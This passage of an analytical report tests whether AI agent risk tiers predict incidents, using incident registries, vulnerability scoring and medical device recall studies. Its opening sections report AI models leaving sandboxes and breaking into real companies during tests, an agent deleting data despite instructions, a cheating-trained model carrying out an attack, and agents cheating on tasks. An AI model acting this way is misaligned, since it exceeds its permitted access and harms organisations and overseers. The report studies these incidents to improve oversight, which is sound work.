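| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable of these models, yet it never tried to leave its sandbox and took harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5. Ranking the models by capability would not reproduce the order in either column. The percentages are poor estimates of behaviour in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke harmful actions. Anthropic also doubts that the results rank the models precisely. Harmful actions are harder to interpret when the model had correctly identified the test as a simulation.

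*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on another Anthropic report, reports coding results that also favour the stronger model. In tests that started partway through a prepared transcript, Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6.

Two comparisons hold capability nearly constant. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, the ordinary Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant of the same model that Anthropic had trained in environments that encourage cheating on tests did so in 38% of runs. In the second comparison, Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in a transcript in which it had broken into a real company, with the same skills and access each time. The model continued to act against the company 69% of the time. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of what remained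 was harmless reading. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

The defender's best reply is that capable agents run for longer and give up less easily. In OpenAI's data, the share of agents that used the message board rose from about zero at the three lowest settings for reasoning effort to about 7% at the highest. Bouke also cites a study that found no unauthorised tool calls in 840 runs, at either low or maximum effort, but its tasks were achievable and its environment blocked the forbidden tools. Persistence may be dangerous mainly when the task is impossible and the environment is open, although two studies with such different set-ups aren't enough to show this.

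The reply does support a narrower claim. If two deployments have similar tasks, configurations and oversight, the one that does more work will probably have more incidents, because of its greater exposure rather than its capability.

### From a higher rate to a useful prediction

A factor can raise the incident rate and still be a poor basis for tiers if other factors affect the rate much more. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 deployments, half use a highly capable model that doubles the incident rate. In each half, one deployment in ten has a misconfiguration that multiplies the rate by 20. A tier based on capability would flag 500 deployments for review, and these would account for 67% of incidents. Flagging the 100 misconfigured deployments instead would cover 69% of incidents with a fifth of the reviews.

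These multipliers are invented, but the break-ins had a similar pattern. They involved four models and all happened in environments built by one partner. Anthropic then searched about 481 million other transcripts, from many kinds of tests and training, and found no other case of similar severity. Knowing which partner built the environment would have helped predict a break-in far more than knowing which model was running.

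Anthropic says that careful checks of the internet connections before the tests began would have helped to reveal the misconfiguration. This weakens a fair objection in defense of capability-based tiers, that assessors have to use what is visible, and anyone could see that the models were capable while nobody knew about the misconfiguration. Checking the connections takes work, but filling in a twelve-dimension scorecard does too.

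At least one case in 2026 did not come from a mistake of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the Institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A permission-based tier would therefore have flagged that deployment.

TrustX ARC rates an agent as high risk if it gets a single top score. The agents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS would probably all have been rated high risk because they could make irreversible changes to live systems. Haiku 4.5 would have been rated high risk because it could reach outside websites. But a scheme that puts 72% of all agents in the high tier has a 27% chance (0.72⁴) of putting all four there even if its tiers are unrelated to incidents. These cases are also famous because the outcome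 was bad or strange, and anyone who scores them now already knows which permission mattered.

### Autonomy in the public records

A fairer test would use many incidents instead of a few famous ones. Kumar and colleagues compiled the largest registry devoted to agents, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record includes a source and a supporting quotation. Some records describe actual harm, while others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated, or reported to the maker, without hurting anyone.

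In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action. Kumar and colleagues sorted these by autonomy and found actual harm in 8% of the records for assistants, the same share for agents that ask for approval, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. They deny that this shows any effect of autonomy, although it looks like strong support for tiers based on autonomy.

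| | Assistant | Asks for approval | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 83 | 25 | 169 | 59 |
| With actual harm | 7 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 40 (24%) | 32 (54%) |
| Attacks and failures in the field | 7 | 2 | 52 | 33 |
| Harmful ones among these | 6 | 2 | 40 | 30 |
| Reported weaknesses and demonstrations | 76 | 23 | 117 | 26 |
| Harmful ones among these | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

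At every level of autonomy, most events in the field were harmful and almost no demonstrations were. The overall share of harmful records differs between levels mainly because demonstrations make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% of those for fully autonomous agents.

In an invented example, two kinds of agent each cause 27 harmful events in a year. Researchers publish 310 demonstrations of weaknesses in the first kind and 23 in the second. Harmful events then make up 27 of 337 records, or 8%, for the first kind and 27 of 50, or 54%, for the second. The second kind looks almost seven times as dangerous, although both caused the same number of harmful events. Researchers could lower the second kind's share to 8% by publishing another 287 demonstrations, without preventing any harm.

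Kumar and colleagues also calculated what share of records at each level of autonomy would involve harm, across the full catalogue, if every level had the same mix of field events and demonstrations. The shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. This doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless, because the adjusted figure for agents that ask for approval depends on very few field events. Even a perfect adjustment would give the share of records with harm, while the question is about the share of deployments.

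The mix of records depends heavily on who publishes. One independent researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records. Excluding those 75 raises the share of records with harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the records from the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry is also limited as a test of tiers because Kumar and colleagues labelled autonomy by what the agent did during the event, whereas an organisation has to choose a tier beforehand. An agent that should have asked for approval but acted alone could be labelled autonomous because of the failure that the tier was meant to predict. The other inputs to tier schemes are mostly missing. The level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and in 390 the sources don't report whether any safeguard worked.

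Wang and colleagues studied the same question with a broader set of 695 incidents from two general databases. They classified 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each step, and 242 as high autonomy, where the system took the lead. They then identified 12 ways in which the interaction between people and the system failed. All 12 occurred at both levels, but some were much more common at one level than the other. The table shows six of the 12, each as a share of the incidents in each group. An incident can count under several.

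| Failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user had asked for | 38% | 38% |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 41% | 17% |
| Users came to depend on the system | 11% | 2% |
| The agent used old permissions for new purposes | 4% | 12% |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the harm | 5% | 8% |
| People saw the problem but had no time to stop it | 1% | 22% |

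The obvious explanation for the last row is that a person who must approve each step has a chance to refuse, whereas the PocketOS agent did its damage in nine seconds. This is a good reason to use backups, delays and narrow access keys with autonomous agents, even though the table can't show how often any agent fails.

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that lowering autonomy changes the form of a failure "rather than whether it produces one". Their data can't support this, because finding the same types of failure at both autonomy levels doesn't show that failures are equally common at both. Finding all 12 types at both levels is also not very surprising, since they defined the categories from a sample that included both low- and high-autonomy incidents. Many of the low-autonomy cases involve chatbots such as Bing Chat rather than agents with tools. The high-autonomy cases are mostly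 more recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

The set is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries that their search had not selected and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed a quarter of the qualifying incidents in the two databases, or about 230.

### What reaches a catalogue

An incident enters a catalogue only if someone notices it, reports it and describes it in enough detail. Some agents' incidents are more likely than others' to pass each of these stages. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into hadn't noticed before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third. In another of Bouke's cases, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. OpenAI detected it on 11 August, and the public learned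 of it on 24 September. A company that examines its logs less thoroughly than these two will find fewer incidents, so its agents will appear safer.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is unusually clear about how its cases were selected. By June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had collected 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous. METR chose the 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Of the public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models, 13 of them about Mythos Preview, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. This difference may only reflect how much each company publishes, so the counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often.

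Bouke's audit has a different bias. Attempts that the environment blocks rarely lead to public reports, so nearly every reported case will involve an environment that failed to block something. In 20 of the 22 cases the environment allowed an effect outside the agent's limits, and in 19 an environment that was meant to be isolated had an open connection to the internet. These counts may overstate how much configuration is to blame, but they do show that open internet connections are a recurring weak point, and one that is fairly easy to check for. Only one of the 22 cases, the Replit deletion, happened in ordinary use. The rest came from tests or training, partly because Bouke required a first-hand report from a developer, evaluator or public body.

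The EU's AI Act bans a small class of "unacceptable" AI uses and places strict duties on a "high-risk" class, but most recorded incidents appear to fall outside both. The MIT AI Risk Repository used a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database. It put 5% in the first class and 26% in the second, leaving 69% outside. An earlier version of the repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 3% and 35% in these classes, leaving 62% outside. The difference may come from new incidents, changes to the classifier, or both.

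The Act's two classes miss most reported incidents, but the result could still be good if they cover few systems. If they cover 5% of all AI systems in use, those systems have about six times the average incident rate (31% of incidents / 5% of systems). If they cover 40%, their rate is below average. Nobody has counted how many systems the classes cover. Even with a count, the tracker would be weak evidence about agents, because it covers every kind of AI and the most common purpose among its incidents is making deepfake videos.

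### Mechanisms, severity and rates

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists. The Replit deletion showed that an agent can make changes despite an instruction to change nothing. The Kiro outage showed that an agent can inherit the authority of the person it works for and so pass a check meant to involve a second person. PocketOS showed that backups are little use if the key that can delete the data can also delete the backups. An organisation can fix all three weaknesses without knowing how common they are.

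Recorded cases also establish a minimum for how severe an incident can be. One coding agent caused a 13-hour outage, so coding agents can cause outages at least that long. Worse incidents than those on record are possible, and METR can't rule out that companies missed or didn't disclose much more severe ones. Catalogues can therefore show that a worst-case tier is too low, but not that it is too high.

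Calculating an incident rate requires knowing how much work the agents do, and the catalogues record only incidents. Kumar and colleagues have 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents and seven for assistants, a ratio of 4.6. If assistants do 100 times as much work as autonomous agents, an autonomous agent is about 460 times as likely to cause harm per unit of work. If autonomous agents do ten times as much work as assistants, they are less than half as likely to cause harm per unit of work. The records are compatible with either estimate and with anything in between.

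Unlike most incident records, Anthropic's first review of the break-ins includes the total number of runs examined. Six of 141,006 test runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. This rate is uncertain, partly because the review missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The total also includes every run in which Claude might have got online, so the rate in the misconfigured environments alone was probably much higher. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise, in which Opus 4.7 mistook the same real company for its fictional target. Mythos 5 accounted for one run. Anthropic didn't publish the number of test runs for each model, so outsiders can't work out whether the more capable model was more likely to break in.

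## Severity classes tested against outcomes: software vulnerabilities and medical devices

Designers of agent tiers have had no outcome data to check the tiers against, but researchers in two other fields have compared ratings with later outcomes. Security teams rate software flaws before they know which ones attackers will use, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into risk classes before they go on sale.

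### What CVSS rates

Each publicly disclosed software flaw gets an entry in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list grew by about 25,000 flaws in 2022 and that companies typically fix only about 15% of their open flaws in a month. Companies therefore need to decide which flaws to fix first.

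FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor answers fixed questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a user's help, and how much the attacker could read, change or shut down. A formula turns the answers into a base score from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), gives the current scale, on which scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and scores of 9.0 or more are "critical". A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a server, without a password or a user's help, usually scores 9.8.

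The CVSS base score for a software vulnerability resembles an agent tier based on capabilities and permissions. It rates what someone could do with the flaw and leans towards the worst case. If a software maker gives no details about a flaw, staff at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) assign it a 10.0, the maximum score.

### How well CVSS predicts exploitation

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) checked the severity scores of 49,599 flaws against a list of 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

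| CVSS score | All flaws | Exploited flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 7,026 | 612 | 8.7% |
| 6 to below 9 | 20,858 | 393 | 1.9% |
| Below 6 | 21,715 | 272 | 1.3% |

Attackers exploited flaws in the top-scoring group about seven times as often as those in the bottom group, so the score does separate flaws to some extent. But a company that fixed every flaw scoring 6 or more would fix 56% of all flaws and 79% of the exploited ones, only 1.4 times as many exploited flaws as if it had picked the same number at random. It would fix about 27 other flaws for each exploited one. If it fixed only flaws scoring 9 or more, it would miss over half of the exploited ones.

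Exploited flaws might differ from the rest in other ways, such as the damage they allow. Allodi and Massacci therefore ran a case-control study, a method they later set out in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014). Researchers in the 1950s used the same method to link smoking with lung cancer, comparing people who had the disease with similar people who didn't. Allodi and Massacci compared exploited flaws with random samples of flaws that had similar potential damage. In the samples from the NVD, attackers had used 5.0% of the flaws scoring 6 or more and 1.4% of those scoring less.

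Allodi and Massacci call the resulting reduction in risk negligible because the gap is only 3.5 percentage points. That seems too harsh, since the gap in percentage points has to be small when exploitation is rare, and 5.0% is still 3.6 times 1.4%. The practical problem is that a cut-off of 6 flags most of the list.

This is partly because almost all flaws score between 8 and 10 for ease of attack, so that part of the scale hardly distinguishes one flaw from another. The base score also leaves out things attackers care about, such as whether someone already sells a working tool. Of the flaws in attack kits on the black market, 76% were on Symantec's list.

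### A score fitted to attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a software flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers fit it to records from intrusion detectors and decoy computers around the world, and they update the scores daily. Version 3 used 1,477 variables, including published attack code, the software's maker, the age of the flaw and the individual CVSS answers. EPSS therefore still uses the information in CVSS, but it derives the weights from recorded exploitation attempts.

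EPSS's developers have tested each version against CVSS. The figures for version 3 come from Jacobs and colleagues, and those for version 4 come from *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, which now develops the score.

| Rule | Share of flaws to fix | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or more, December 2022 | 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same amount of work | 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
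| CVSS of 7 or more, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, similar recall | 6% | about 75% | 47% |

In the 2025 comparison, a team following CVSS would fix about 16 unexploited flaws for each exploited one, while a team following EPSS would fix about one. Raising the CVSS cut-off doesn't solve this. In the sample used for *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), raising it from 8 to 10 reduced recall from 48.9% to 14.9% and increased precision only from 8.2% to 9.5%.

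The latest version, from June 2026, ranks flaws even better. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. On this ranking scale, random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. The announcement gives no recall or precision at a particular cut-off, so the table's figures are more useful for comparing EPSS with CVSS.

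EPSS has an advantage in these tests because attackers keep using the same flaws. The detectors recorded attacks on 12,243 different flaws in six and a half years, and on nearly 8,000 in December 2022 alone. A model can therefore do well by identifying flaws that have been under attack for years, which is easier than predicting which new flaws attackers will exploit.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a test closer to that problem. They took 38,368 flaws published from mid-March to December 2025, reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after publication, and used each score to select 5% of the flaws. Over the next 180 days, the US government added 40 of the 38,368 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 and the CVSS selection five, while a random selection would have included two on average. Among flaws from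 early 2026, the EPSS selection included three of 11 and the CVSS selection four, too few to show which score does better. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were in neither selection.

These results look far worse than the 90% recall in the developers' test, partly because a month-old flaw has little history. The two tests also used different outcomes. The government's catalogue is much smaller than the set of flaws with detected attacks, so some flaws that Martinuz and Ceravolo counted as false alarms may also have been attacked.

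Another weakness of the CVSS list was that most of it depended on how ties were broken. Of its 1,919 places in 2025, 1,678 went to flaws with a score of exactly 9.8. There were 3,743 such flaws, and Martinuz and Ceravolo took the earliest published. Other choices could have found from three to nine of the 40, all fewer than EPSS found.

One vulnerability in their data illustrates the value of updating predictions. A week after its publication in December 2025, CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS probability of 3.5%, and both methods selected it. Three weeks later, the NVD had scored it at 8.8, which dropped it from the CVSS list. Its EPSS probability had by then risen to 63.8%. The vulnerability entered the government's catalogue in March 2026.

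### A severity score is not a forecast

The designers of CVSS can fairly reply that they never meant the base score to predict attacks. According to CISO2CISO's *cvss v40 user guide* (2023), a copy of the official guide, the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Users can add information about current threats and their own systems. If they add none, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* assumes the most severe values for both. The NVD publishes only base scores, so most people see scores that assume the worst case.

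Severity still matters, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS estimates neither the impact of an attack nor the effect of a company's own defences. Suppose one flaw has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million loss and another has a 40% chance of causing a $10,000 loss. EPSS would rank the second flaw first, although its expected loss is $4,000 and the first flaw's is $20,000. The studies above also count every exploited flaw equally, so they don't test whether CVSS rates severity correctly.

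But the defence doesn't cover how organisations use the score. A rule such as "fix everything above 7" makes sense only if the flaws above 7 will cause most of the harm. Allodi and Massacci quote guidance in which the US government told organisations to use base scores to help set repair priorities.

Organisations can make the same mistake with agent tiers. If an organisation puts agents in the high tier because of their worst case, then assigns nearly all its reviewers to that tier because it expects the incidents there, it is using a severity rating as a forecast. A separate likelihood rating, updated as each agent builds up a record, would be better for forecasting. Large tiers also leave many agents tied. If 72% of agents are in the high tier and reviewers have time for only 5%, they will have to choose among those agents on some other basis.

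### Medical devices

The FDA classes tongue depressors as low-risk, powered wheelchairs as moderate-risk and implanted pacemakers as high-risk. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the maker to run a clinical trial. Moderate-risk devices usually go through a lighter process called 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Most studies use product recalls as the outcome, so "recall" from here on means a product recall, not the statistical measure.

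Most medical devices on the market took the lighter regulatory route, 510(k) clearance, so one would expect them to account for a large share of recalls even if they were safer than average. That share made the route look more dangerous in early studies. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, describes an analysis by Zuckerman and colleagues in which 80 of the 113 most serious recalls (71%) involved devices with 510(k) clearance.

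*Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* cites a study by Day and colleagues that calculated recalls per device. Among products from 20 companies, the 8,202 cleared devices had 1,461 recalls and the 7,789 approved devices had 121, a rate 11.5 times as high for the cleared devices.

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found the opposite. The study followed 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017 and accounted for how long each had been on sale.

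| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 310 | 28,246 |
| Recalled at least once | 84 (27.1%) | 3,012 (10.7%) |
| Had a recall of the most serious kind | 16 (5.2%) | 216 (0.8%) |

At any given time after reaching the market, an approved device was 2.7 times as likely as a cleared one to have its first recall, and 7.3 times as likely to have its first recall of the most serious kind.

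Dubin and colleagues think the disagreement comes largely from how studies count devices. Makers of approved devices file "supplements" when they change a design or a label, and earlier researchers probably counted each supplement as another device. If each of the 310 approved devices had 20 supplements, this method would count 6,510 "devices", and the same number of recalls would give a recall rate of 1.3%. Cleared devices would then seem eight times as risky as approved ones.

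Devices in the FDA's higher-risk classes therefore seem more likely to be recalled, but they account for few of the recalls. Approved devices made up only 2.7% of the recalled devices and 6.9% of those with the most serious recalls. Among cleared devices, makers recalled 16.1% of those in radiology and 2.6% of those in physical medicine, a wider gap than the one between approved and cleared devices. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found a recall rate of 6.2% among 3,194 cleared devices for plastic surgery.

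A recall happens when a device has a fault, someone notices it and the maker or the FDA acts, so recall rates depend on more than how dangerous devices are. Approved devices more often have follow-up studies after they go on sale. Suppose 10% of devices in both groups have a serious fault, and that people find 90% of the faults in approved devices but 33% of those in cleared ones. The recall rates would be 9% and 3.3%, a ratio of 2.7 between two equally dangerous groups. Heavy use also reveals faults, and Dubin and colleagues couldn't adjust for it. The clinical trials can instead lower recall rates by keeping faulty devices from reaching patients.

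The larger gap for the most serious recalls is harder to attribute to closer monitoring, since people are likely to notice deaths and severe injuries anyway. But the gap exists partly because the FDA grades both devices and recalls by the harm they could do, so the same battery fault would probably count as more serious in a pacemaker than in a wheelchair. Recall data also omit some harmful products, such as the Essure sterilisation implant, which Bayer withdrew without a formal recall.

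The classes can't distinguish much among AI-enabled devices because nearly all of them went through 510(k) clearance. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this route doesn't require makers to test a device on people in advance. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, half of them within about 1.2 years of authorisation. That rate isn't comparable with the 10.7% for cleared devices in general, because many of the AI-enabled ones hadn't been on sale for long.

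Evidence of testing may be a better guide within this group. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a statistical model that linked missing information about clinical performance studies to a higher risk of recall. The link doesn't prove that a study would have prevented the recalls, because makers that skip such studies may be less careful in other ways.

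### What carries over to agents

The device studies show how counting can distort incident rates. If an organisation treats every new prompt or model update as a new deployment, its incident rate per deployment will fall without any agent becoming safer. If it does this only for high-tier agents, it could repeat the mistake made with the supplements and conclude that the high tier is the safe one. It will also find more incidents among high-tier agents if it reads their logs more closely, so it needs to review a sample of low-tier agents just as closely.

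The success of EPSS is harder to repeat for AI agents. Known software flaws are recorded in a shared list, and a flaw is the same wherever the software runs, so an attack in one country is evidence about servers in another. Nobody keeps a comparable list of agent deployments. A retailer's refund agent has its own permissions, payment limits and staff, so a similar agent elsewhere may behave quite differently.

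Attack detectors also record attempts against targets that have already fixed the flaw, so acting on a high EPSS score hardly affects the data used to test that score. But when a reviewer stops an agent's wrong payment, no incident is recorded, so the high tier looks safer than it would be without the reviewer.

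## The outcome data that a test of agent tiers would need

Testing agent tiers first requires building a list of deployments, including those without incidents. Existing catalogues leave these out. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site for the records that Kumar and colleagues analysed, carries a notice that it gives no deployment base rates.

### One row per deployment and month

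The dataset would have one row for each deployment in each month, with an extra row whenever the owner changes the model, the permissions or the oversight during the month. Each deployment would keep the same identifier, so that researchers don't count an agent with many updates as several agents, as they probably did with the supplements to medical devices. The table shows an invented row for the retailer's refund agent.

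| Field | Refund agent in March | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tier and component scores, with the date | Medium, set on 10 January before launch: impact 4, autonomy 4, tool access 20 | Later changes of tier can pass for predictions |
| Model version | The exact version, in use since 2 February | A new model's incidents count against a tier chosen for the old one |
| Permissions | Instructions limit refunds to $200, but the access key allows $5,000 | Nobody can tell a bad scoring rule from a wrong list of permissions |
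| Oversight in force | Staff opened 310 of 9,000 cases | A low incident rate could come from a safe agent or a careful reviewer |
| Exposure | 9,000 sessions, 36,000 tool calls, 7,200 refunds | Busy agents look dangerous and idle ones look safe |
| Incidents, with date, loss and causes | Two double payments, of $85 and $140 | There is no outcome to predict, or a $5 error counts the same as a $5 million one |
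| Near misses | 11 wrong refunds that staff stopped | Months without an incident provide very little information |

The data should record the tier each deployment had before any incident, because an incident can lead managers to change the tier. Suppose an organisation has 10,000 deployments, assigns 1,000 of them to the high tier at random, and has incidents in 100. About 10 of those will be in the high tier. After reviewing the agents involved, managers move half of the other 90 into the high tier. A list downloaded after these changes will show 55 of the 100 incidents in the high tier and an incident rate there more than ten times the rate elsewhere, even though the original tiers had no predictive value.

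The component scores show why a scheme failed. With only the label "medium", a researcher can tell that the tiers don't work, but not whether the designers chose the wrong inputs or weighted the right ones badly. The bank ING's rules for IT changes had the second problem, at least in part. But the scores can't replace a measure of exposure. The tool score in *Recursive Governance* counts the tools in an agent's declared toolset, so an agent that uses a payment tool once a year gets the same points as one that uses it every minute.

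The data need separate columns for permissions and oversight because either can change without the other. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, which depends on what the tool does and how hard it is to undo. A clerk's approval doesn't make a bank transfer any easier to reverse. If one column recorded both permissions and oversight, adding an approval step would look like a change in what the agent can do.

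The oversight column also needs regular updates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable, and users already do this on their own. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. But an agent's autonomy score could still become wrong within months without anyone having decided to change its autonomy.

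A "human in the loop" checkbox is too crude for this column. At the second autonomy level in *Recursive Governance*, a person may intervene but the action goes ahead after a time limit, so the same level covers a clerk who reads every payment and one who is away and reads none. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring how often reviewers detect a problem, how well they intervene and whether they recover from it. Counting the cases that staff opened is a modest start, and most case-handling software can record that number.

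### Four ways to count exposure

Agent-months are the easiest unit to collect, but two agents may do very different amounts of work in a month. In a later study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people used it for an average of 20 hours a week, or about 87 hours a month. An agent that monitors a warehouse around the clock runs for about 730 hours a month, but both count as one agent-month.

Sessions measure use more directly, but there is no standard rule for when a session ends, and an agent that never stops might have only one. Tool calls are a finer unit, but their number depends on how the developer built the tools, since one call can run a script that makes 50 changes and another can look up a postcode. Counting only irreversible actions most closely tracks the moments when an agent can do lasting damage, but someone has to decide which actions qualify. It also omits harm from actions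 that change nothing, such as telling one customer another customer's address.

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a company runs coding agents and refund agents for the same number of months.

| | Coding agents | Refund agents | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 10 | 5 | |
| Agent-months | 100 | 100 | Coding, 2 times |
| Sessions | 20,000 | 50,000 | Coding, 5 times |
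| Tool calls | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | Refund, 5 times |
| Irreversible actions | 2,000 | 40,000 | Coding, 40 times |

The refund agents have 2.5 incidents per 100,000 tool calls, and the coding agents have 0.5. A manager could justify putting the refund agents in the higher tier by citing this rate, or the coding agents by citing any of the other three.

The best unit depends on what the tier controls. If a high tier requires a supervisor to watch the agent all month, incidents per agent-month show where that supervisor would see the most incidents. If it requires a clerk to approve each irreversible action, incidents per irreversible action show how often an approval could prevent harm. Collecting all four counts takes little work once the agent's logs exist, but the researchers should choose the main one before they see the incidents, so that they can't pick whichever makes the tiers look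 best.

### Anthropic's million tool calls

The study that reported the Claude Code figures also contains the closest thing to public exposure data for agents in general. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API, which lets other companies' software use Claude. Claude then rated each call in context. By its ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 73% had a human involved in some way. 0.8% were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

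About 8,000 calls in the sample were irreversible, so a study that counts irreversible actions would have to examine roughly 125 calls to find one. The three percentages don't show how the categories overlap, so the irreversible calls could all be among the roughly 200,000 with no visible safeguard, or none of them could be. Humans were involved in 67% of calls for the most complex tasks and 87% for the simplest.

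Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data, so the figures depend on Claude's judgement. In the cases they could check, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The 73% figure for human involvement is therefore an upper bound. On the other hand, some customers may have people checking the work later, where Anthropic can't observe it.

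Sampling by tool call also gives the most weight to the busiest agents. Suppose one agent makes 1,000 calls a day under close human supervision, while nine others make 10 calls each without any. A human is involved in 92% of the calls but in only 10% of the deployments. Tiers apply to deployments, but Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into sessions, let alone deployments.

Other limits matter more for a test of tiers. The data cover one provider from late 2025 to early 2026, and they include safety tests as well as real work. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security exercises, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether an agent's cryptocurrency trades took place. The data don't link any call to later harm. The sample also shows the mix of activity but not the total amount. A sample of a million calls would give the same percentages whether it came from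 a billion calls or a trillion, but the same number of incidents would mean a rate 1,000 times lower if the total were a trillion.

These gaps exist partly because different parties hold different parts of the information. A model provider can count calls and knows the model version. The company that deploys the agent knows the tier, the real permissions and its own losses. Someone who acted on bad advice may be the only person who knows it caused harm. A complete row needs data from at least the provider and the deploying company.

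### How many incidents a test needs

Suppose the true rates are 1 incident per 1,000 agent-months in the low tier and 2 in the high tier. A doubling like this would be useful to know about, although it is a much smaller gap than the one in the earlier table of 10,000 deployments. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if no difference exists. For two groups of equal size, the standard approximation is:

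agent-months in each tier = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)²

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the result is 7.84 × 0.003 / 0.000001, or about 23,500 agent-months in each tier, which is nearly 2,000 agents per tier for a year. On average, the low tier would have about 24 incidents and the high tier about 47.

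Most of the information comes from those 71 incidents. If the tiers made no difference, each incident would be equally likely to fall in either tier. If the high tier were twice as dangerous, two thirds of incidents would fall there, and it takes about 70 incidents to distinguish that split from an even one. The table shows how the requirement changes.

| True rates per 1,000 agent-months | Agent-months in each tier | Expected incidents in total |
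|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 7,800 | 31 |
| 1 and 2 | 23,500 | 71 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 78,400 | 196 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 2,350,000 | 71 |

A company with 50 agents in each tier collects 600 agent-months per tier in a year, so it would need 39 years to detect a doubling of the incident rate. Most organisations would have to pool their data to run the test, and then compare tiers within each organisation to avoid the distortion seen in pooled software projects.

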